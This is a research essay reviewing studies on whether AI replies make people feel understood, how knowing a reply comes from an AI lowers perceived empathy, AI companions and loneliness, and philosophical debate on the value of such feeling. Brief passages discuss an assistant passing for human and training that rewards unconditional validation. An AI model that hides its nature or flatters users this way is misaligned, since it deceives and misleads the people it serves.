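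In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton explains why a formula should beat most people. He compares AI replies to the average guess of a cow's weight at a 1906 livestock fair, which was nearly right even though individual guesses were far off. A model trained on millions of comforting messages produces something like their average, without the clumsy remark that spoils a particular person's attempt. This fits the uniformity that Gueorguieva and colleagues found. But training on raters' preferences could also produce that uniformity, since it would keep rewarding replies that follow a well-liked pattern, and none of these studies separates the two causes.

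### What the label does

Most of the ratings so far came from observers, but Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked the people who received the replies. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers labelled each reply as human or AI, and the label was sometimes false. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood than the human replies, and the AI was also better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so recipients felt about equally heard by either source when the labels were accurate.

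*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of labelling studies, nine in total with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies to participants' emotional experiences, and the researchers varied only the label, presenting some replies as the work of another person. People rated the replies they thought were human as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The result held for different AI models, reply lengths and delays. People also gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies if they suspected the writer had used AI.

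In the first of these studies, participants waited 60 seconds for their reply, and believing it came from a human raised its empathy rating by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a difference of 0.47 among 272 people. The group that knew an AI had written the reply still rated it above 8 out of 10.

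The label matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that showed understanding of the person's emotions, shared those emotions or expressed care. The label made almost no difference to ratings of the replies that showed understanding, but it lowered ratings of the other two kinds, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine understands their situation, but much less willing to believe that it feels for them. The label may therefore lower felt understanding less than it lowers perceived empathy. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that it still lowers felt understanding, but they measured feeling heard, which includes feeling valued and is therefore closer to care.

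Trained human helpers don't reliably close the gap either. In the four experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people read accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one human and one GPT-4 reply. The human writers in the third experiment were volunteers from a Toronto crisis helpline. GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale when readers weren't told who wrote each reply, and 0.38 points higher when they were. In a similar experiment, where the human writers were laypeople selected for their compassionate writing, telling readers who wrote each reply cut GPT-4's lead from 0.65 to 0.27.

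The fourth experiment again used helpline volunteers and told readers throughout who wrote each reply. Readers also rated how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4 led by 0.55 points on caring but only 0.24 on understanding, so its advantage was largest on caring, the quality people are least inclined to credit to a machine. There were only five helpline volunteers, and they were trained for telephone calls, where people can convey a lot through voice and pauses. In writing they did no better than the selected laypeople, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 would beat them on the phone.

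Human involvement may not remove the penalty for an AI label. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labeled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than advice labeled as AI. They rated advice labeled as coming from a human working with AI no higher than advice labeled as AI alone. The physician-revised drafts that scored highest in Kokita and colleagues' blinded comparison might therefore lose some of their advantage if patients learned that AI had helped write them.

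In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people rate relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4, labelled as human, labelled as AI or unlabelled. GPT-4's advice scored 0.50 standard deviations higher for detecting the recipient's emotions and 0.34 higher for motivation to engage with them. The label made no significant difference to any rating, but it may have had an effect too small for the study to detect, since GPT-4's advice averaged 4.32 for motivation when labelled as human and 4.13 when labelled as AI.

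Two features of this study could have weakened the label's effect. First, the researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, so an AI label may have been hard to believe or easy to forget. They excluded 288 of the 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions. Second, the advice was for somebody else's friend, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants had just written about their own lives. Whether anyone really cares may matter more to a person who wants comfort than to a reader judging prose.

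### Rating the AI higher and choosing the human

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them, whereas researchers made that choice in the studies above. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it.

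| Study | Participants | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined suffering | 152 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined suffering | 196 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3. Imagined good and bad events | 195 | Crisis responders, selected laypeople | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 | Online crowd workers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

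The first figure in the last column combines ratings of the reply with ratings of how it made participants feel. The other three cover only how comforted, cared for and validated participants felt. Wenger and colleagues call this "feeling heard", although none of the questions asks whether the participant felt understood.

In the fourth and most realistic study, participants described six situations from their own lives for which they wanted an empathetic response, and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. The researchers obtained real replies to two of the situations, one from a human and one from an AI if the participant had chosen both, and delivered them about eight hours later. Again, participants preferred humans overall but rated the AI's replies higher. They also felt slightly more heard by the AI even with accurate labels, unlike Yin and colleagues' participants. But they had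 chosen an AI for those situations, whereas Yin and colleagues assigned replies at random.

The preference for humans is consistent but not strong. People with no preference would choose the human half the time. In the fourth study, about a quarter of participants chose the AI for most of their situations. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that the preference may reflect a general reluctance to take advice from algorithms rather than something specific to empathy. Unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to explain it, since Cameron reports in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people who use AI more often were no more willing to choose its empathy.

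Rubin and colleagues found a similar preference when they offered people a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait for the human. Some waited just so that a human would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. Ratings of a reply's wording can't explain that choice. Whether these people were right to want a human reader depends on what feeling understood is worth.

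A common explanation for the preference is effort. A friend who sits through a difficult conversation gives up time and energy, which shows that the other person matters to them, while a chatbot gives up nothing. Wenger and colleagues found mixed support for this idea. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort also seemed more empathic, and this link was stronger for human replies. In their second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 more points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if a person had written the AI's reply, or a thorough reply may look effortful whoever writes it. The link could also run the other way, with people assuming that a reply they found empathic took effort.

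### What training can change

An empathy rating thus reflects the wording of the reply, the effort it seems to have taken and what the rater believes about its author. Training can change the wording directly, for example by making an assistant validate more, ask more questions or drop the six numbered strategies. It can also make a reply seem to have taken more effort, because readers have only the text to judge by. A reply that mentions each detail of the user's message suggests careful reading. Such detail is some evidence of care when a person writes the reply, because it takes time, but a model can be trained to include it whenever it is wanted.

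Training can't change the fact that an AI wrote the reply. It could change users' beliefs about who wrote it only by making the assistant pass for a human, which would be deception.

Blinded ratings miss the third influence. If a developer trains a reward model on ratings from people who weren't told who wrote the replies, the reward predicts how empathic a reply would seem to someone who doesn't know its source, but the assistant's users do know. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that knowing lowers some replies' scores more than others, since the penalty fell mainly on replies that shared feelings or expressed care. The reward could therefore rank replies in the wrong order, which matters more than scoring them all too high.

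A made-up example shows how this could mislead training. Suppose the assistant can tell the woman that its heart aches for her, or that after five months of hospital trips her sister's remark must have felt like being erased. Blinded raters give the first reply 4.5 and the second 4.3. Users who know they are talking to an AI rate the first reply 0.6 lower, because they don't believe its heart aches, and the second 0.1 lower. These users therefore prefer the second reply, 4.2 to 3.9, but a reward built on the blinded ratings would still train the assistant to write the first.

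Telling the raters that an AI wrote both replies would largely solve this problem. But it would not capture the preference that Wenger and colleagues found, because raters who compare two replies from an assistant cannot choose to hear from a person instead.

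## Does feeling understood make people better off?

People who feel understood tend to be better off, but the link is clearest for feelings that a conversation changes immediately, such as closeness and loneliness. Over days and months, a lot seems to depend on what else the listener provides. Most of the evidence comes from therapists, doctors and friends, because researchers have studied them for decades and AI companions for only a few years.

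Howcroft and colleagues start from the view that empathic care improves patients' pain, distress and quality of life, but they pooled only ratings of empathy, which don't show whether people recover better when they feel understood. Psychotherapy researchers have studied that question most.

### Empathy and the outcome of therapy

*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) pooled 57 studies with 3,599 therapy clients. Each study measured the therapist's empathy and an outcome, such as change in the client's symptoms. The average correlation was 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.34, so empathy accounted for about 9% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation depended on how researchers measured empathy.

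| Measure of the therapist's empathy | Correlation with outcome | Number of results | High scorers with above-median outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 | 60% |
| Observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 | 58% |
| Therapist's own rating | 0.20 | 11 | 56% |
| Test of accuracy | 0.08 | 5 | 53% |

The last column translates each correlation *r* into the share of clients who are in the better half for outcome, among the half whose therapists score higher on the measure. If both scores follow bell curves, this share is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 50% when there is no correlation.

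Clients' ratings of a therapist's empathy roughly measure whether they feel understood, while accuracy tests aim to measure whether the therapist understands them correctly. The table therefore seems to show that feeling understood predicts outcomes better than being accurately understood. The gap between client ratings and accuracy tests was statistically clear, although client ratings did not clearly predict outcomes better than observers' or therapists' ratings. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, repeated the analysis with 82 samples and 6,138 clients. The average correlation between empathy and outcome was 0.28, and accuracy tests were again the weakest predictor.

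However, the accuracy tests were crude. A therapist typically filled in a personality questionnaire or symptom list as they thought the client would, and researchers compared the two sets of answers. Someone could correctly guess that the woman who quarrelled with her sister would call herself irritable, and still not see that she is ashamed of what she shouted. *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (2019) studied emotions instead, and found that when therapists misjudged them, clients reported more symptoms at the next session. The 0.08 may reflect poor tests, so it is weak evidence that accurate understanding doesn't matter.

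The 0.32 correlation may also be too high, because some of the outcomes, such as clients' satisfaction with therapy, overlapped with feeling understood. A client who likes the therapist will probably rate both empathy and satisfaction highly. Elliott and colleagues did find slightly stronger correlations for broad outcomes like satisfaction.

*Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* shows a similar pattern outside therapy. Patients who rated their oncologist as more empathic were more satisfied and had better emotional well-being (p < 0.001 for both). They also felt less anxious, though the evidence for this was much weaker (p = 0.04). The oncologists' ratings of their own empathy predicted none of these outcomes and correlated only weakly with the patients' ratings (0.12).

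### Why the correlation may not carry over to training

A correlation across clients doesn't show that making clients feel more understood would make them better off, because those who feel well understood also differ from other clients in other ways.

Some clients are easier to understand. Early research cited by Elliott and colleagues found more empathy with clients who were brighter and less impaired, and these clients might have done well with almost any therapist. According to Mad in America, a website that covers psychiatry research, the 2018 review concluded that empathy in therapy may depend on the client as much as on the therapist.

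Suppose that clients differ in openness, and that openness correlates at 0.55 with both feeling understood and improvement. Even if feeling understood had no effect on improvement, the two would correlate at about 0.30 (0.55 × 0.55), which is roughly what the reviews found. In that case, an assistant that made clients feel more understood by agreeing with them would not make them more open, so they would improve no more than before.

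Feeling understood could also be a result of getting better, since people whose lives are improving may credit their therapist. Studies that measure clients repeatedly make this less likely to be the full explanation. According to the Australian Counselling Association's magazine, these studies suggest that the relationship with the therapist improves before the client's well-being does. But openness could still explain both, since a client who is beginning to open up might warm to the therapist this week and feel better next month.

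A therapist's accurate understanding of a client may also cause both the feeling of being understood and the recovery. Elliott and colleagues describe Mark, a client with anxiety attacks who soon felt understood in therapy. During the first few sessions, though, his therapist missed his repeated hints that his early relationship with his parents mattered. When she took up the hints, he realised how neglected he had felt as a child, and his anxiety decreased over the following sessions. One case that therapists chose as an illustration proves little, but Mark could have given a high rating for feeling understood in the first session, before his therapist understood what seems to have helped him most.

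Sounding understanding is not enough to make people better off. An empathic reflection is a remark that conveys the therapist's understanding of what the client has said, such as "so it felt as if five months counted for nothing". *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found almost no relation between therapists' use of these remarks and outcomes, whether measured in the client's next words, after the session or after the whole treatment. In an earlier count of 14 studies, eight found no association, five found a negative association and only one found a positive association.

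This is a reason for caution about AI assistants, because most of the replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed open by paraphrasing and validating. But the therapy researchers counted perceptive and clumsy reflections the same. Therapists might also reflect more when a client is struggling, which would hide any benefit.

### Trials of more empathic clinicians

Random assignment would remove most of these doubts, but Elliott and colleagues consider it unethical to assign clients to therapists known to lack empathy. Researchers can instead train some clinicians to be more empathic and compare their patients with those of clinicians without that training.

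*Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* describes a review by Howick and colleagues of seven randomised trials of this kind. Some patients had chronic pain or irritable bowel syndrome, others were anxious or distressed by cancer, and one trial measured satisfaction after a primary care visit. The average standardised mean difference was −0.18 (interval −0.32 to −0.03), meaning that patients of the trained clinicians had less pain, distress or other trouble. By the conversion used earlier for empathy ratings, a randomly chosen patient of a trained clinician has about a 55% chance of doing better than a patient of an untrained one. The same conversion gives an AI reply a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a human one, so even a large lead in perceived empathy might produce only a small gain in health.

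The effect could be small because empathy does little, or because a training course changes clinicians' behaviour only a little, and the average alone can't distinguish these explanations. The trials also changed more than how understood patients felt. A clinician who learns to listen may discover a symptom the patient would otherwise have kept quiet about, or explain the treatment better. *A price tag on clinical empathy* (Howick, Mittoo and colleagues, 2020) reports that, according to randomised trials, "empathic positive communication" can reduce pain and improve satisfaction and quality of life compared with usual care. But the encouragement in such communication might relieve pain without making patients feel any better understood.

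These trials are still the best evidence that empathic care causes people to do better. They support training an assistant to listen well, ask questions and explain, but give much less support to rewarding whatever makes users say they feel understood.

### Comfort and recovery

In *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, Nils and Rimé (2012) distinguished between comforting someone who is upset and helping them see the event differently. They showed 89 people (average age 20.5) a short video with testimony from girls forced into prostitution, cruelty at livestock markets and scenes from Nazi concentration camps. Each participant then talked about it for five to ten minutes with someone close to them, usually a friend, who was secretly following the researchers' instructions.

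The researchers told some listeners to show empathy, understanding and sympathy, and others to stay emotionally neutral. They told some listeners in each group to also offer a more hopeful view of the film. These listeners pointed out, for example, that the footage had helped to close the markets and tighten laws on sex tourism, and that people also develop vaccines and help the homeless. The rest gave no opinion. Two days later, 81 of the participants came back and watched the film again. In the table, a dash means the researchers found no significant difference.

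| Outcome | Empathic listener | Neutral listener | Hopeful view | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset by the film, same day (1 to 10) | 7.01 | 6.23 | 6.17 | 7.10 |
| Closeness to listener, same day (1 to 7) | 6.46 | 5.95 | – | – |
| Loneliness, same day (20 to 100) | 30.60 | 35.09 | – | – |
| Upset by the film, two days later | – | – | 5.70 | 7.08 |
| Closeness and loneliness, two days later | – | – | – | – |

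Empathy made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but slightly more upset. These effects had faded two days later. The hopeful view did not improve closeness or loneliness, but it reduced distress on the same day and still reduced it by about 0.6 standard deviations at the second viewing.

Participants also rated how much the conversation had benefited them. Those with empathic listeners gave it 4.51 out of 7 and those with neutral listeners 3.96, a difference that could be due to chance (p < 0.10). The hopeful view made no significant difference to this rating, although it had reduced participants' distress. This was so even though one of the rating's three questions asked whether the conversation had given them a different perspective. Participants were evidently poor judges of what had helped them. A reward model trained on their ratings would probably score comforting responses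 highly, and would give little extra credit to responses that help people reconsider.

Rimé's theory explains why comfort fades. An upsetting event contradicts something a person wants or believes, and whenever they remember the event and judge it the same way, they feel the same emotion again. Comfort calms the emotion but doesn't change the judgement. If the woman still believes that her sister knows about the five months of hospital trips and dismisses them, she will be angry every time she recalls the phone call. The probing reply's question is whether her sister knows, and the answer could change how she judges the remark.

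The theory also explains why people rarely ask for this kind of help. When asked why they talk about something upsetting, most people mention support, validation or comfort, and few mention wanting to see the event differently. Soon after the event, they tend to cling to their first view of it. So an assistant that gives users what they want in the moment will often not help them see the event differently, which is the help with lasting benefits.

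Nils and Rimé found no interaction between empathy and the hopeful view, so their effects roughly add up. On the same day, empathy raised distress by 0.78 points and the hopeful view lowered it by 0.93. Compared with a neutral listener who offers no opinion, a listener who offers both should therefore leave people about equally upset that day, but feeling closer to the listener and less upset when they encounter the event again. The probing reply is meant to combine the two.

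These results may not fully apply to private troubles. A film about strangers is easier to reinterpret than a quarrel with a sister, and a friend who suddenly shows no sympathy may be unsettling. Each of the four groups had only about 22 people. Nils and Rimé also measured closeness rather than felt understanding, although an empathic listener presumably increased both. Their result agrees with a 2004 experiment by Lepore and colleagues, in which people talked about an upsetting film with a stranger working for the researchers. People whose listener challenged their view recovered better than those who didn't talk at all, but people with a supportive listener did not.

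### When closeness and distress rise together

When comfort wears off, people have a reason to seek more of it. Psychologists use the term *co-rumination* for friends repeatedly discussing the same problems and dwelling on the bad feelings. Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) linked it to better friendships, but also to depression and poorer emotional adjustment.

Suppose the woman rings the same friend every evening for a month, and every evening the friend agrees that her sister is selfish. They grow closer, and if someone asked the woman after each call how understood she felt, she would give a high rating every time. But the birthday is getting nearer, and she has gone over the quarrel 30 times without learning anything new about it.

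Co-rumination may be partly a symptom of depression, since people who are becoming depressed have more troubles to discuss. The friendship research also doesn't establish that talking to an assistant has the same effect. But a friend will eventually get tired of the subject or ask why the person hasn't done something about the problem. An assistant is available at any hour, and if its developers reward it for making each conversation feel good, that training does little to encourage it to change the subject.

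### AI companions over minutes and weeks

AI companions are chatbots designed for friendship and company. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, make the strongest case that feeling understood by one is good for people. They proposed that companions relieve loneliness mainly by making users feel heard, and tested this against the rival explanation that companions do so by performing well, for example by replying promptly and keeping track of the conversation.

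*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises results showing that using an AI companion reduced loneliness, both in single sessions and over a week, and that feeling heard drove the effect. The companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

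The companion helped more than YouTube, the journal or the task assistant, so the benefit didn't come only from distraction, putting feelings into words or chatting with a machine. A stranger is a modest standard for human company, however, and matching one doesn't mean that a companion can match a friend who has known the user for years.

It is less certain that feeling heard explains the relief from loneliness than that the relief occurs. De Freitas and colleagues tested feeling heard as a mediator, a step through which the companion reduces loneliness. Researchers check whether people who felt more heard also became less lonely, and whether this accounts for the difference between conditions. That check relies on a correlation even when a trial randomly assigns people to chatbots. For example, a good mood after the chat may have led someone to report feeling both more heard and less lonely.

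Feeling heard also overlaps with the outcome being measured. Loneliness is partly the sense that nobody understands you, and the widely used UCLA Loneliness Scale, which Nils and Rimé used, includes questions about this. So it's not surprising that a chat that makes people feel heard also makes them less lonely for a while. That relief is worth something because loneliness is unpleasant in itself, but it is weak evidence about outcomes further from the feeling, such as whether users sleep better or make up with a sister.

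A few users report much larger benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped keep them from suicide. An effect like that would barely change an average loneliness score. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these users would have found help elsewhere.

*Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* (Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found modest but statistically significant reductions in depression and anxiety among users of mental health chatbots. It also cites reviews of whether users form an alliance with digital programs, like the bond between a client and a therapist. Users can form something like an alliance, but it may not predict outcomes as it does in face-to-face therapy. We therefore can't assume that the correlation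 of 0.32 between clients' ratings and outcomes holds for assistants.

Mahat-Shamir and colleagues distinguish between feeling supported, short-term relief of symptoms, and lasting change in how people see themselves and others. In their view, chatbots mostly restate a user's own account in a more orderly form, whereas lasting change often requires another person who sees what the user cannot.

Their description fits the soothing reply well but is less convincing as a limit on what a chatbot can do. Nils and Rimé's listeners got their hopeful view of the film from a sheet of instructions, and that view still reduced distress two days later. An assistant can likewise ask about something the user has left out, as the probing reply does. But two days of relief after a film is much less than lasting change, so this result answers only part of their argument.

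### A year of companionship

Over longer periods the evidence is less favourable. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where chatbots play fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey. The study measured how large a part chatbots played in users' daily lives, how much users turned to them for company and how much they confided in them.

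Users who were heavily involved at the start tended to remain so. Those who were more involved at the end had lower well-being, even after the researchers controlled for well-being at the start. Involvement at the start did not directly predict later well-being once the researchers controlled for later involvement.

Zhang and colleagues found that less time with other people largely explained the link. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a very small loss of well-being through reduced in-person time, about 0.02 standard deviations.

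Chatbots may not have caused this loss. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so users may have turned to chatbots because they had become isolated or unhappy. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not take part in the second survey. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure how understood users felt. People who confide in a chatbot probably tend to feel understood by it, but the study can't show whether users who felt most understood fared better or worse than others who used chatbots just as much.

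Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a 2026 paper by Folk and Dunn, that links companion use to greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less social contact offline. These findings are compatible with the relief De Freitas and colleagues found. A companion could make its user less lonely each evening while their social life shrinks over time. Or people who are already lonely could use companions more and get some real comfort from them. It is hard to distinguish these two cases by surveying existing users.

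### Where the feeling tracks welfare

The table sorts the results by time scale and comparison.

| Time scale | Source of support | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Empathic friend | Neutral friend | Closer and less lonely, but more upset |
| Two days | Empathic friend | Neutral friend | No clear difference |
| Up to a week | AI companion | YouTube, a journal, a task assistant | More relief from loneliness |
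| Up to a week | AI companion | Human stranger | Similar relief from loneliness |
| Course of therapy | Therapist the client finds empathic | Therapist the client finds less empathic | Better outcomes (correlation 0.32) |
| A year | Heavier use of AI companions | Lighter use | Slightly lower well-being |

Time alone doesn't explain the pattern. Therapy in the 2018 review lasted 25 sessions on average, according to Mad in America, and clients who felt more understood still tended to have better outcomes at the end. But a therapist also provides treatment, and a client who feels understood may say more, come back next week and try what the therapist suggests. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, empathy without a new perspective had no lasting effect. Most plausibly, feeling understood reliably eases loneliness for a while, but helps in the longer run mainly when it comes with something else that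 helps, such as treatment or a new perspective.

That reading could be wrong, because the long-term evidence is all correlational. Researchers can test it more directly with AI than with therapists, because they can change an assistant's manner while keeping the rest of it mostly the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, for use in randomised trials with repeated conversations. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the versions differed in even steps along this range, and the warmer ones wrote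 as coherently as the others.

But relationship-seeking is broader than making someone feel understood. A model that tells a user it missed them is relationship-seeking, yet it shows no grasp of their situation, so any effect of relationship-seeking on welfare may not come from feeling understood. To isolate the effect of feeling understood, researchers could randomly assign people to assistants that give the same advice and ask the same questions but differ in how well they acknowledge what the user has said. The researchers would need to ask weeks later how the users were doing and, in the woman's case, whether she and her sister both came to the birthday.

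## Is the feeling worth having when no person is doing the understanding?

Feeling understood might be valuable in itself, apart from any effect on loneliness or health. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether this is still true when an AI produces the feeling. They disagree partly about what AI can do and partly about what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, the feeling has value whatever causes it. On other views, its value depends on what the person wants or on whether the understanding is real.

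### The case for expressed empathy

In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues examine what a machine's expressions of empathy do for people, setting aside whether it can have empathy. They argue that such expressions can leave people feeling validated, understood and cared about, and that people would flourish more if more of them felt this way. Users can benefit even if they believe the empathy is only simulated, much as viewers get caught up in the life of a television character. The paper also cites research in which people confided more in virtual agents because they were less afraid of judgement, and felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person.

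Inzlicht and his co-authors qualify this praise. They call it "dishonest and manipulative" to hide from users that the empathy comes from an AI. They also worry that unconditional empathy from an AI could validate someone's wish to exploit the people close to them. Training that rewards only the feeling of being understood would push an assistant towards unconditional empathy, so their case for empathic AI does not support maximising that feeling.

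### What a person gives up

Inzlicht (2024), in *The Anti-Anti Approach*, later explained that the paper was mainly a defence of AI against a critique by the neuroscientist Anat Perry. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, gives two reasons why AI empathy falls short. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote and dispute both. Her first reason is that knowing an AI wrote the words "demolishes any potential for sensing" that anyone shares one's pain or joy. Her second is that human empathy takes time and effort, which shows that the recipient matters. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, write that an AI "would react with comparable enthusiasm to anyone else".

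"Demolishes" is too strong a claim about felt understanding, since an AI label barely lowered ratings of replies that showed understanding. The argument from effort holds up better. One explanation of why effort matters, from *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), is that human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister gets an hour on the phone with a friend, she learns that the friend will probably also support her if the birthday goes badly. An hour with an assistant gives her no such evidence about anyone.

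Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child even if the child thinks the parent is faking it. This is a fair answer to Perry's first reason, but it also weakens the case for AI because, by the same reasoning, a user's warm feelings can't show that an AI's empathy has the same value as a parent's.

They also imagine an algorithm tuned to put one person ahead of everyone else. That might make a user feel special, but a company could give every user such an algorithm, and none of the algorithms would have given up anything to listen.

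### Empathy and recognition

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that no technical progress will let AI supply the empathy patients need from doctors and nurses. They define clinical empathy as using one's own emotions to imagine what a particular moment feels like to the patient. They cite evidence that patients reveal more of their history to a doctor who seems emotionally attuned, follow treatment more closely when the doctor seems genuinely worried, and cope better with bad news. An AI may learn to recognise emotions, but they think it could help a patient only by accident, because it has no emotions to guide it and no intention to help.

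It seems an assistant can help people reliably without intending to, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm, and developers can test whether its replies help. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the research, notes that healthcare usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which doesn't require sharing those feelings.

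Montemayor and colleagues also concede that the clinical benefits depend on the patient *feeling* that someone empathises. They argue that patients who think the AI cares about them are being deceived, while those who know it doesn't will probably miss the main benefits, which depend on feeling that someone is paying attention and worrying about them. They would accept an AI that works like a "smart journal" and gives informed patients feedback on their emotions, provided nobody calls it empathy.

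Kreitmair (2025) argues in *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* that AI lacks something more basic than empathy, which she calls recognition. The term comes from the philosopher Hegel, and to recognise someone in this sense is to treat them as a subject whose reasons count. In Kreitmair's example, Mrs Miller wants to postpone a heart test because her son has a new baby and no other family. Her cardiologist takes this seriously as a reason but still advises her not to wait.

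Kreitmair contrasts the cardiologist with Linda, a chatbot that phones patients after they leave hospital. In the company's demonstration, Linda asks a man about his grandchildren and his dog while captions describe this as building rapport and expressing empathy. Kreitmair calls this "as-if recognition". She argues that real recognition is voluntary and mutual and requires a capacity for consciousness, and that Linda meets none of these conditions. She says Linda no more expresses empathy than a refrigerator expresses remorse. Inzlicht and his co-authors use "expressions of empathy" to mean only the words, so they and Kreitmair disagree here partly about what the phrase means.

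Kreitmair's point about acceptance matters more for training. A counsellor's acceptance is meaningful, she argues, because the counsellor could have disapproved. If an assistant would reassure the woman no matter what she had shouted at her sister, she can't learn from its reassurance how badly she behaved. She would learn more from an assistant that sometimes disagreed with her, although Kreitmair still wouldn't call its approval acceptance.

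Kreitmair's argument concerns clinical encounters, in which she thinks patients can justifiably expect recognition. She doesn't object to chatbots that book appointments or answer factual questions. Someone who opens a general assistant may not expect recognition, in which case its absence breaks no promise. But Kreitmair thinks most clinical encounters need recognition even when the patient doesn't expect it, and her reasoning about acceptance could apply to any conversation in which people reveal something they are ashamed of.

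### Three accounts of welfare

The weight of these arguments depends on what welfare consists of. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems could themselves have welfare, sets out the main theories. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant. According to desire satisfaction theories, it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship or knowledge, can be good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them.

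In the table, the woman feels equally understood in all four conversations. The table is based on the assumptions that the assistant doesn't care about her and that understanding her correctly doesn't require consciousness.

| She talks to | Hedonism: pleasant feeling | Desire: comfort | Desire: being understood correctly | Desire: someone who cares | Objective list: real relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
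| A friend who sees her shame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A friend who sees only anger | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant that identifies her shame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An assistant that identifies only anger | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Hedonism supports the position of Inzlicht and his co-authors. The feeling is pleasant, so it is good in itself, and a lack of effort or recognition matters only if it makes the experience less pleasant. On this view, the arguments of Perry and of Montemayor and colleagues matter only as predictions about how people feel once they know an AI is the source. But hedonists also count the unpleasant feelings that come later. If the soothing reply gives the woman one good evening and leads to years of missing her sister, it makes her worse off. So even under hedonism, the theory most favourable to the feeling, a developer shouldn't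 simply maximise it.

A well-known objection to hedonism is the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a convincing illusion of a happy life. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. An assistant involves much less illusion, because its users usually know what it is, and it may understand their situation correctly.

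On a desire satisfaction theory, the value of the feeling depends on what the woman wants. If she wants comfort, the assistant provides it. If she wants to be understood correctly, an assistant that mistakes her shame for anger leaves that desire unsatisfied, even if she feels understood and never finds out about the mistake. If she wants someone to choose to spend time on her, Perry is right that an assistant can't do this. People evidently differ in how much they want a human response. In one of Perry's experiments, according to the magazine Nautilus, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for one rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

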